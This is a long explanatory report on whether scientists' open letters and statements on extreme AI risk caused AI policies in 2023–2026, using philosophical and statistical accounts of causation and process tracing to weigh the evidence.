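# Did scientists' statements on AI risk cause AI policy? How to judge the evidence

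## The statements, the policies and the claims made about them

Since March 2023, many of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have signed public statements about its most extreme risks, including human extinction. The most prominent are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. Over the same years, governments have held hearings, convened summits, founded institutes to test AI models and passed some laws. Several of these measures resemble what the scientists had asked for.

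Observers and participants disagree about why the policies resemble the statements. Some signatories believe that the statements moved governments to act. A rival explanation is that rapid advances in AI, and later a run of accidents, alarmed both scientists and officials, so that the statements and the policies have the same causes. Some people also suspect that officials used the warnings to lend respectability to what they already wanted to do. Comparing these explanations requires knowing what the scientists asked for, who signed, and which official acts are in question. The statements differ from one another more than the loose term "the letters" suggests.

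### Four statements

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the best-known of these statements, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

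Besides the pause, the letter proposed a programme for legislators. The signatories wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and watermarks to tell real material from synthetic. They also wanted auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption they expected. The list is so broad that almost any serious AI law would overlap with some item on it, which makes it hard to credit the letter with any particular law.

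On 29 March Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. A figure of 50,000 also circulated in 2023, but the institute gave the number as "more than 30,000" that September, so the lower count seems safer. Neither number should be relied on heavily. In the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the organisers admitted that the letter had leaked before its embargo ended and that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names to the list. They said they had since made sure that the names at the top were genuine.

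The second statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released it on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement expresses a judgement about how much attention the risk deserves but names no law, agency or pause, so a government could claim that almost any action honours it.

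That brevity helped to attract an unusual mix of signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who headed two of the companies whose products were at issue. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed. An announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted the absence of Meta's executives. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, signed too, so the statement did not come wholly from outside government. This complicates any simple account of scientists influencing officials.

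The center said it aimed to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously, meaning that each worried expert would learn how many others were worried. The forum announcement expressed the hope that the sentence would bring extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can voice in politics without ridicule. The statement proposed no specific measures, so no clause of any law could match its text. If it influenced policy, it presumably did so by changing what officials thought respectable or urgent.

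The third statement, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), is an academic paper and by far the most detailed of the four. A first version appeared online in October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the journal *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors describe it as a "short consensus paper". Most are computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, but the group also includes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several scholars of law and governance.

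The authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted regulators to require whistleblower protection, incident reports, registration of key information about frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and monitoring of supercomputer use. They also wanted outside auditors to have deep access to a model from the start of its development. They argued that developers should bear the burden of proof by making "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits of risk. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, they also proposed requirements that take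 effect automatically when systems reach set levels of capability, and relax if progress slows.

An official could draft a bill from this paper, but hardly from the one-sentence statement. The version in *Science*, however, is partly a response to policy. It credits China, the United States, the European Union and Britain with "positive steps" on frontier AI, then argues that existing plans "fall critically short". Anyone tracing influence on an act of late 2023 has to work from the October 2023 text, because the later one already takes account of what governments did.

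The Future of Life Institute organised the fourth statement two years after the first version of that paper. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. They want the ban to last until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this differs from the 2023 request for a temporary pause.

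The institute's own index dates this statement 22 September 2025, but the date to use is 22 October. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared that day, and the organisers give the same date in a newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures when the newsletter went out, and 134,015 on the institute's website by 2026. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao signed, as did eight Nobel laureates, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and seven former members of Congress from both parties. Because so many entertainers and politicians signed, it is less purely a statement by scientists than the *Science* paper, though scientists lent it much of its authority.

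### Other kinds of expert text

All four are consensus statements, a term used from here on for public texts that state a shared judgement or demand and are signed by many recognised scientists. People often confuse them with three other kinds of document, each of which would reach governments by a different route.

Governments also commission scientific assessments. The leading example on AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. When an official cites such a report, that is weak evidence that scientists changed the official's mind from outside government, because a government had asked for the advice and expected to use it.

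Employees' letters carry weight because the signatories have inside knowledge, but their employer's involvement can make a letter's effect hard to judge. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, said that the company had helped to shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. If Washington then acted, it would be hard to separate the effect of the employees' signatures from that of Altman's discussions.

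Lobbying for a named bill is another kind of case. Scientists who write to a legislature in support of a specific bill, as some did over California's frontier AI bills, are joining a process that others began. The bill already has a text and faces a vote, so one can at least ask whether the letter changed a clause or a vote. A call for "a prohibition" or "a global priority" can't be checked this way because it isn't tied to a specific text or vote.

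Some statements do not fit neatly into one category. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter in October 2026 asking for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The letter is a consensus statement, but it is more specific than most.

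### What a signature expressed

Eminent people who sign an open letter may not believe every line of it. In the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec, checked this for the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They got 37 contributions from 143 emails, and they interviewed 21 people.

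Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, expressed the more usual attitude: "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

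The respondents all wanted to slow the race between companies and get people's attention. Some wanted to reach developers, who might welcome a reason to be careful, while others had the public or regulators in mind. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. None of the respondents thought that society could leave AI entirely to the free market, but beyond that they wanted very different things. Some would have been content with more scrutiny of training data, while a few mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

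The sample is small and far from random. It over-represents MIT and includes only people willing to talk to students about a controversial signature, so it cannot show what 30,000 people thought. But it is enough to show that not every expert who signed the letter expected catastrophe and wanted exactly this remedy. The organisers conceded this in their answers to questions, writing that not all signatories agreed with them "a hundred percent".

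The interviews also bear on how to judge whether the letter succeeded. It failed in its central demand, since no laboratory paused, but its defenders judge it by the attention it won. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Semafor six months later that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and had wanted to make the conversation respectable (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He said this after the letter had failed to bring about a pause, so he may have revised his account of its aims to fit the result. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews make his account more believable, because many signatories already described their aims that way before those six months were over. But attention is a much vaguer goal than a pause, and almost any later speech or hearing can count as a success.

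### The official acts in question

In this report, "uptake" means an official act that matches something a statement asked for, whatever caused the act. Much of the argument concerns measures from 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) lists several that came after the letter, and Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), published the same week, names others. Fortune (2023), reporting around the time of the Bletchley summit, mentioned two further acts alongside a stricter statement that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed. The table also includes the California law of 2025, which the institute welcomed in the newsletter that announced its superintelligence statement.

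| Official act | Date | Closest request in the four statements | Who connects the act with a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US congressional hearings on large-scale AI risks | 2023 | No specific request | Future of Life Institute, as following the pause letter |
| AI companies' voluntary safety commitments to the White House | July 2023 | Shared safety protocols (pause letter) | Axios, as following the pause letter |
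| Stronger draft of the EU's AI Act | 2023; final act 2024 | Regulation and oversight of highly capable systems (pause letter) | Future of Life Institute, as following the pause letter |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Tracking of capable systems and computing power (pause letter) | Fortune, as a comparison only |
| Bletchley summit and declaration | November 2023 | International governance (*Science* paper) | Axios, through the hopes of the pause letter's organiser |
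| California's Senate Bill 53 | Signed September 2025 | Incident reports and whistleblower protection (*Science* paper) | Future of Life Institute reports the law but does not credit a statement |

The claims in the last column are weaker than the usual retellings. "Following" describes only the order of events, and a comparison is weaker still. The organisers also did not think the policies fulfilled their requests. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task". A year after the letter, the institute was still writing that lawmakers "must have the courage to deliver" (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

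### Three accounts of the link

Stuart Russell has made the boldest claim for the pause letter. He had long told a story in which an alien civilisation emails humanity to announce its arrival and gets an out-of-office reply. In the institute's six-month collection of comments, he added that "After the pause letter, humanity and its governments returned to the office" and read the message. Tegmark was nearly as direct, telling Albergotti, "You started getting hearings in the Senate." He described politicians as suddenly at ease with the subject and pointed to polls in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

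Other signatories claim less. In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström said that "we put the safety issue and the risk issue on the public agenda", which is a claim about debate, not legislation. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, said in the same article that the Overton window seemed to have shifted, but did not say why. Häggström was even more cautious in his scholarly work. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) discussed whether the two open letters of spring 2023 had drawn attention away from more immediate harms of AI. He reported that the early data suggested the opposite, but with "plenty of confounders preventing any strong conclusions about causal effects". Claims that the letters led to legislation face the same problem.

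Campaigners have a reply to the claim that governments would have acted anyway. Elmore argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that people forget how much resistance a cause once met, so its victories later "seem like foregone conclusions". She recalls that when she began organising for a pause in the United States, AI safety experts around her told her it was all but impossible. Elmore has a stake in the value of campaigning, but the bias she describes is plausible and would lead observers to give statements too little credit.

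On the second account, events caused the policy. The clearest version concerns 2026. Axios' July article attributes the pressure for government intervention to a series of disclosures by the AI companies. It begins with the announcement in April that an unreleased Anthropic model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, "jolting the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". The article adds that warnings about AI safety had circulated for a decade without ever producing a reckoning of this size from the industry. Three years earlier, Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who signed the pause letter, had told Struckman and Kupiec that many people think "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it".

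For 2023, the best evidence for this account may come from Tegmark himself. Asked why he had organised the letter, he said that AI had advanced much faster than experts predicted, that GPT-4 had arrived, and that there was "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" which people were afraid to voice. If so, the same model release prompted the letter and worried the public, and it could have worried senators without any letter. Tegmark would answer that the letter gave people the permission they needed to speak. Both explanations can be true, which is part of why the question is hard.

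Fewer people openly argue that governments used the statements as cover, and the idea tends to appear in complaints about something else. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the pause letter, said after six months that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". His complaint was about inaction, but it is consistent with the idea that leaders used the scientists' statements to appear serious while changing little. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) comes closer to an accusation. It discusses Anthropic's June 2026 call for a way to coordinate a pause, and describes the growing ties between AI developers, US security agencies and geopolitical rivalry as "potentially troublesome". It also notes that the Trump administration had issued an executive order two days earlier. But it is about a company's proposal, not any of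 the four statements.

Häggström also reports that some critics accuse people of raising extreme risks on purpose to distract from present harms. In that case the warnings would be a cover for the people who issue them, not for officials who use them. None of these writers identifies a measure that a government had already settled on and then justified with one of the four statements, so for now the claim that officials used the statements as cover is more a hypothesis than a finding.

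"Cover" can also mean something more favourable to the signatories. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec that the pause letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He meant that some people inside the companies already wanted to slow down and could now do so with less risk. Likewise, an official who wants to act but fears looking foolish might use a statement as an excuse, and might not have acted without it.

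## What it means to say that a statement caused a policy

An official might want a law but propose it only after a statement by eminent scientists has made it respectable. One observer might say that the statement caused the law, and another that the official's own wishes caused it and the statement was a pretext. They could agree about every fact and still disagree, because they mean different things by "caused". Some of the disagreement about the 2023 letters probably arises for the same reason.

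### The usual argument

People who credit a statement with a policy usually reason in roughly this way:

1. The policy matches what the statement asked for.
2. The officials who made the policy knew of the statement.
3. The statement came first.
4. No other cause was enough to produce the policy.

Therefore, the policy happened because of the statement.

It is fairly easy to check whether a policy matches a statement, whether officials knew of the statement, and whether the statement came first, but together these facts are far from enough to show that the statement caused the policy. If GPT-4's release alarmed scientists and senators equally, the scientists' letter would still come before the Senate hearing, because scientists can write a letter in a week while senators need months to arrange a hearing. The senators would know of the letter, and the hearing would match its concerns, even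 if the letter had no effect.

A statement can cause a policy it didn't ask for, even if the officials responsible don't know about the statement. A call for a six-month pause could lead a government to found a testing institute that the signatories never mentioned. An official who has never heard of a letter may respond to a colleague or a newspaper editor who has read it. The statement must come before the policy, but its publication date is not always the right date to compare. The pause letter leaked before its embargo ended, so somebody could in principle have reacted to it before publication.

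The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, which is ambiguous. It might mean that no single rival cause was enough on its own to produce the policy. That reading is too weak, because several rivals, such as a new model, worried voters and a bill already in draft, could have been enough together. Or it might mean that everything else present at the time combined was not enough. If the policy had some sufficient cause, the conclusion follows from this stronger reading without the other three premises. But the stronger reading amounts to saying that the policy would not have happened without the statement, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise for the same reasons.

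Even the stronger reading establishes less than it seems to if lawmaking is partly a matter of luck. Suppose the other causes gave a bill an even chance of passing. They were not enough to guarantee the law, but the bill would still have had a 50% chance of passing without the statement. The stronger reading is too strict in another respect, because a statement can cause a law even if something else would have brought the law about in its absence.

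### Counterfactual dependence

The philosopher David Lewis started from the idea that a cause makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, in his theory, one actual event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The test is to imagine the possible situation that differs least from real history but lacks the supposed cause, and ask whether the effect still occurs.

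Lewis held the past fixed up to about the moment of the change. This matters for the pause letter, which appeared in the same month as GPT-4. Someone might reason that without GPT-4 there would have been no letter, so a world with no letter is a world with no GPT-4, and in that world nobody would have held hearings. Lewis called this kind of reasoning "backtracking" and excluded it. In the proper comparison GPT-4 comes out on schedule, alarms everyone just as much, and only the letter is missing. It is then much less obvious that the hearings would have disappeared too. (How to fill in the rest of such a comparison is a problem of its own, which comes up later with the rival causes.)

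Lewis also required cause and effect to be distinct, so that neither is part of the other. Representative Ted Lieu's signature on the one-sentence statement shows that a legislator took extinction risk seriously, but it is part of the statement, so it can't also be one of the statement's effects.

For events that depend on chance, Lewis counted something as a cause only if the effect's chance would have been "much less" without it. What counts as "much less" is open to argument. A statement that raised a bill's chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.6 might not qualify, though most campaigners would consider that increase a success.

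On Lewis's account, dependence is enough for causation, but causation can also exist without it.

### Mackie's INUS condition

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie discussed a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was sufficient for the fire only in combination with other conditions, namely flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Those conditions were not sufficient without the short circuit. The whole set was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned stove could have started one. Mackie called a cause like the short circuit an INUS condition, an Insufficient but Necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient for the result.

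In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. If P is the passage of a law, A might be the scientists' letter, and X might be the combination of a minister who wants a bill, an existing draft and time in the legislative timetable. Y would cover every other way the law could come about, such as an accident serious enough that parliament felt it had to act.

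Mackie thought that someone who says "A caused P" is often making four claims. In this example they are:

- the letter is at least an INUS condition of the law;
- the letter appeared;
- the willing minister, the draft and the free slot were all in place;
- no other complete route to the law was present.

A critic can dispute any of these, and different evidence would settle each objection. They might say, for example, that no draft existed, or that a serious accident had just happened.

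Mackie added that causal claims are relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which one is looking for a difference. If a man exposed to radiation develops skin cancer, the radiation may explain why he became ill now and not earlier, but it can't explain why he became ill when other men with the same exposure did not. Similarly, the pause letter might help to explain why a government acted in 2023 and not in 2022, but its existence can't explain why that government acted while another, whose officials had read the same letter, did nothing. Some difference between the two governments has to explain that.

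### Two letters, a backup and a decided minister

Lewis's test and Mackie's conditions usually agree in simple cases. Both become less reliable when more than one cause could have produced the outcome, as is normal in politics.

An outcome is overdetermined when two or more active causes are each enough to produce it alone. This would happen if two groups of scientists published letters on the same morning, each enough to make a minister introduce a bill, and she read both and introduced it. If only one letter had appeared, she would still have introduced the bill, so the bill does not depend on either letter in particular, although it does depend on there being at least one. Mackie compared such cases to two bullets passing through a man's heart at once, and thought that the ordinary idea of a cause does not clearly settle whether either bullet caused his death.

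In *Probabilities of causation*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that if two switches feed the same bulb equally, people regard each as a contributory cause of the light. He reached the same judgement by testing one switch with the other disconnected. The letters can be tested the same way. If either letter had not existed, the bill would have depended on the other, so it seems fair to say that both contributed. Neither group could fairly say that the bill happened because of its own letter alone.

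If the minister instead acts only when both letters appear, the bill depends entirely on each letter, and both groups can truthfully report that there would have been no bill without them. A donor who funded both groups and added up their reports would count two bills. Credit of this kind does not divide into shares that sum to 100 percent, so anyone who claims that a statement deserves "30 percent of the credit" must also give a rule for dividing it.

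In the case of the backup letter, by contrast, one group publishes a letter on Monday. Another group, equally eminent, has a similar letter ready for Wednesday but shelves it after seeing the first. On Friday the minister reads a briefing about Monday's letter and introduces a bill. Without Monday's letter, Wednesday's would have produced the same bill, so the bill does not depend on Monday's letter. Yet Monday's letter plainly caused the bill, and the shelved letter played no part. This is called pre-emption, where one cause produces the outcome before a backup can.

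Lewis dealt with such cases by looking for a chain of dependence. The briefing depended on Monday's letter, and the bill depended on the briefing because the second letter was in a drawer by Friday. On his account, Monday's letter therefore caused the bill. Mackie reached a similar verdict with a different argument. In his example, two men commit a crime, and their boss would have sent others if they had not. That alternative sequence of events included the two men's failure to act, so it was never completed, because they did act.

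A historian would be right to say that Monday's letter was the cause of the bill. That is less useful to someone deciding whether the letter was worth the effort, because the bill would have come within days without it.

It gets harder if both letters go out. Say that Monday's letter convinces the minister on Tuesday, and the other arrives on Friday, when she has made up her mind. Lewis's chain now breaks, because the second letter is on its way the whole time and would have rescued the bill at any stage. Philosophers who use structural equations, which spell out how each event depends on others, have a better answer. Let L1 and L2 stand for the sending of the letters, C1 and C2 for each letter convincing the minister, and B for the bill:

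- C1 = L1
- C2 = L2 and not C1
- B = C1 or C2

If only the first letter is removed, C2 becomes true and the bill survives. But if C2 is held at its actual value, false, removing the first letter makes the bill disappear. If C1 is held at its actual value, true, and the second letter is removed, the bill stays. So the first letter caused the bill and the second did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article applies the same method to two children throwing rocks at a bottle, where the slower rock flies through the space where the bottle had been.

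Someone who knows only that two letters were sent and a bill followed cannot tell which letter mattered. Pearl illustrates the difficulty with a circuit in which turning on one switch disconnects the other, although the two switches look equivalent from outside. To find out which letter mattered, one needs to know when the minister made up her mind and what she had read by then.

Finally, suppose a minister settles on a bill in February. The letter appears in March, and she quotes it when she introduces the bill in April. In the closest case in the philosophical literature, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the senior officer, so only the major's order makes them advance. Lewis later explained this in terms of influence, which one event has on another if small changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second occurred. The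 soldiers would have responded to a different order from the major but not to one from the sergeant. Likewise, the minister's bill would have been the same if the scientists had asked for slightly different things.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the soldiers would have obeyed the sergeant if he had shouted a different order before the major did. Similarly, a letter sent in January might have shaped the minister's decision. Lewis had to treat such changes as too distant from what happened to count, and it isn't clear how to measure that distance.

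The minister's decision also didn't guarantee that the bill would pass. She may have made up her mind in February and still lacked the votes. If three wavering members supported the bill because scientists had endorsed it, and it passed by two votes, the letter changed the outcome even though it had no effect on her decision. That she had already decided is a good objection to the claim that the letter persuaded her, but it doesn't settle whether the letter helped the bill pass.

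### Which outcome?

"The policy" can mean several things, and a statement might change one of them without changing the others. A claim that a statement caused a policy therefore needs to specify both the outcome and the alternative it is being compared with.

| Outcome | The contrast | An example of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Officials take up the subject or ignore it | Would the US Senate have held hearings on AI risk in 2023? |
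| Wording | The text contains this clause or another | Would California's Senate Bill 53 have protected whistleblowers? |
| Adoption | The measure passes or fails | Would Senate Bill 53 have become law at all? |
| Date | The measure passes now or later | Would President Biden have signed his executive order in 2024 instead of October 2023? |
| Strictness | The duties are heavier or lighter | Would the EU have kept the milder draft of its AI Act? |

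An example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett shows why the date should have its own row. Heavy rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The February fire would not have happened as it did without the rain, but most people would say only that the rain caused the delay, and would not say that it caused the fire. Jonathan Schaffer and others include this kind of contrast in the idea of causation itself, so that a full causal claim has four parts: a cause, an alternative to that cause, an effect, and an alternative to that effect.

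A statement's effect also depends on the alternative it is compared with. The signatories' one-sentence statement may have one effect relative to silence and another relative to a detailed programme. A campaigner choosing between two drafts cares about the second comparison.

Much of the credit that people such as Olle Häggström give the pause letter is for an effect on the agenda, which is the first row of the table. Evidence of that effect is not necessarily evidence about adoption, because legislatures discuss many things they never regulate.

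### The probability that a law needed the statement

Nobody can rerun history without a statement to see whether the policy would still have happened, so in most cases the best possible answer is a probability. Pearl defined the probability of necessity as the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. People often confuse this with how much the statement raised the chance of the policy.

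Take some invented numbers. A law passes with probability 0.6 if scientists publish a statement and 0.5 if they don't. The difference is 0.1. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the formula for the probability of necessity under two assumptions:

(0.6 − 0.5) / 0.6 = 1/6

Consider 100 similar governments, of which 50 would pass a law without a statement and 60 would pass it with one. If the 50 would pass it in either case, only 10 of the 60 laws passed after a statement depended on it, and those 10 look the same on the surface as the other 50. So when a law follows a statement, there is a one in six chance that the law would not have passed without it.

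One of the two assumptions is monotonicity, which means that the statement never stops a law that would otherwise have passed. This is doubtful, because a demand for a moratorium might frighten industry into lobbying harder, or make a modest bill look like part of an extreme campaign. Without monotonicity, the formula gives only a lower limit, and the probability could lie anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6. At the upper end, the statement persuades all 50 governments that would not have acted and deters 40 of the 50 that would. Sixty still pass the law, but 50 of them needed the statement. The totals are the same at both ends of the range, so each law the statement blocks means that one more of the laws that passed must have needed it.

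The other assumption is exogeneity, which means that nothing makes both the statement and the law more likely. This is probably false for AI. Scientists may write letters in the months after an alarming new model appears, when governments are also most inclined to act. Suppose that in such months the law would have had a 0.56 chance even with no statement, compared with 0.5 in quieter months. The right comparison is then between 0.6 and 0.56, and the chance that an enacted law needed the statement falls from one in six to one in fifteen. Tian and Pearl supply a correction for this, but using it requires knowing how likely the law would have been without the statement, which is what is in dispute.

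Tian and Pearl also note that American courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for saying that an exposure more probably than not caused an illness. By that standard, a statement would have to double a law's chance of passing before we could say that the law probably would not have passed without it. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 falls well short. Such a rise may still be worth pursuing, because publishing a letter takes little effort and a law can matter a great deal.

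Someone deciding whether to write a statement needs another number, the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that a statement would produce a law in a place that has neither. With the same figures and assumptions, it is 0.1 / 0.5, or one in five. The same two probabilities therefore give 0.1, one in six or one in five, depending on the question.

None of these numbers comes from observation, because there are not 100 similar governments and each law passes only once. Pearl's framework treats the probability as uncertainty about hidden background facts, such as how firmly the minister had made up her mind. An analyst updates their beliefs about those facts using what happened, supposes the statement was never made, and works out what would have followed. This is a reasonable way to make a judgement more rigorous, but it assumes that the background facts fully determine the outcome.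 Pearl shows that the probability of necessity has no unique value if a vote was truly a matter of chance.

### When the statement only brings a law forward

The example so far has ignored time. Suppose 0.6 and 0.5 are the chances that the law passes by the end of 2025 with and without the statement, and that the chance of it passing by the end of 2030 is 0.9 either way. On the same assumptions, there is a one in six chance that a law in force at the end of 2025 would not have passed by then without the statement. But the statement makes no difference to whether there is a law by the end of 2030. Someone who says that the statement "caused the law" and someone who says that "it would have happened anyway" may both be right if they have different deadlines in mind.

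Pearl set this complication aside by considering only whether an event occurs within a fixed period, and he noted that epidemiologists have separate measures for whether an effect occurs and for when. Anyone estimating the effect of a statement has to choose a period and state it. The choice matters more than usual for frontier AI. A law passed two years earlier could cover several generations of models it would otherwise have missed, so hastening a law is an achievement even if the law was certain to pass eventually.

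Strictness can be handled in a similar way, but the answers get less precise. Divide the same invented probabilities among three outcomes:

| Outcome | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Weak law | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Strict law | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The chance of some law is still 0.5 without the statement and 0.6 with it. Suppose the chance of a strict law is 0.1 without the statement and 0.3 with it. Assume again that there is no common cause and that the statement never weakens a law. If a strict law passes, the chance that it would not have been strict without the statement is (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.3, or two in three. This is four times the chance that an enacted law would not have passed without the statement. A statement could therefore be the probable reason a law is strict even if the law would probably have passed without it.

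But we can't tell from these figures what a government with a strict law would have done without the statement. The 10 governments in 100 that gained a law because of the statement might all have passed strict ones, or all weak ones. The chance that a government with a strict law would otherwise have had no law could therefore be anywhere from zero to one in three. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the probability of necessity to ordered outcomes like these and gives general methods for finding such ranges. For most questions about ordered outcomes, assuming that the cause never lowers the outcome is not enough to get a single number.

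### Attribution and contribution

Attribution is the claim that an outcome, or a stated share of it, happened because of a given cause. This is hard to establish, so it is natural to make the weaker claim of contribution, that the statement was one of the causes that together produced the outcome. A contributing cause is close to what Mackie called an INUS condition. Contribution suits cases in which a letter, a draft bill and a worried public all mattered.

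People who evaluate aid and government programmes have developed a method for supporting such claims, called contribution analysis. According to BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, John Mayne, who created the method, set out six steps, which evaluators now tend to repeat in a loop. They first decide exactly what kind of causal question they are asking. They then set out how the programme was supposed to lead to the result, and look for rival explanations and for evidence on each link. For an open letter, the links might run from publication to press coverage, then to a minister's briefing, and then to a clause in a bill.

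In a later article, Mayne argues that a credible contribution claim needs a causal narrative of this kind, and that the opinions of the people involved are not central to it. That seems right for AI statements. Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell believe that the pause letter drew governments' attention, and they may be correct, but their belief is weak evidence about which causal links held. The same is true of an official's claim that no letter ever swayed her.

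Critics can fairly object that contribution claims are too easy to satisfy. Mackie thought that we can call something a cause without being able to say what the other conditions were. This is true of ordinary speech, since people knew that striking a match lights it long before they understood the chemistry. In politics, it lets a campaigner claim influence for almost any speech, film or newspaper column about AI before 2023, because each might have been part of some set of conditions that led to some hearing. Oxygen, as Pearl notes, is part of the set that produces every house fire, but nobody accepts it as an explanation. If a claim of contribution is true of everything that came before a law, we learn nothing from it about the letter in particular.

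A claim that a statement caused a policy is worth making only if it could turn out to be false. The person making it should name the outcome, such as a clause in a particular bill, and the other conditions that worked together with the statement. They should also give reasons to think that those conditions would not have been enough without it. "The letter contributed to AI regulation" meets none of these requirements. "The letter persuaded a committee chair, who already had a draft, to add a reporting duty that the draft lacked" could meet all of them, and a copy of the earlier draft that already contained the duty would refute it.

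A contribution claim made this precise still depends on what would have happened otherwise, but the question is narrower. To establish contribution, one has to show that the conditions working alongside the letter would not have been enough without it. To attribute the law to the letter, in the sense that there would have been no law without it, one also has to show that nothing else would have led to the law, including the second letter on the minister's desk and the accident that would have happened the following spring.

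## How much a piece of evidence should count

Suppose eminent scientists publish a statement asking governments to make AI developers report serious accidents, and six months later a minister introduces a bill with that requirement. If the statement helped to put the requirement in the bill, it should have left traces along the way. An investigator can look for those traces, a method political scientists call process tracing.

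Some traces are worth far more than others. The minister might praise the scientists in a speech, and an official might write in the margin of a draft that the duty comes from their statement. Both mention the scientists, but almost any minister with a bill to sell would make the speech. (The bill is imaginary, and so are all the probabilities attached to it below.)

### Van Evera's four tests

The political scientist Van Evera judged evidence by two properties of the prediction it tests (*Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, 1997). A prediction is certain if the theory's being true would almost guarantee it, and unique if no other plausible theory makes it. Both properties are matters of degree, and combining high and low levels of each gives four types of test.

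A hoop test has high certainty and little uniqueness. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but his being there is weak evidence of guilt because thousands of innocent people were there too. For the accident-reporting duty, a hoop test would be whether anyone who shaped the clause had come across the scientists' proposal, directly or through someone else, before settling the wording. If the duty was already in a draft written before the scientists began circulating their text, the claim about this clause fails. Passing the test proves little, because most officials who work on AI will have heard of a famous statement.

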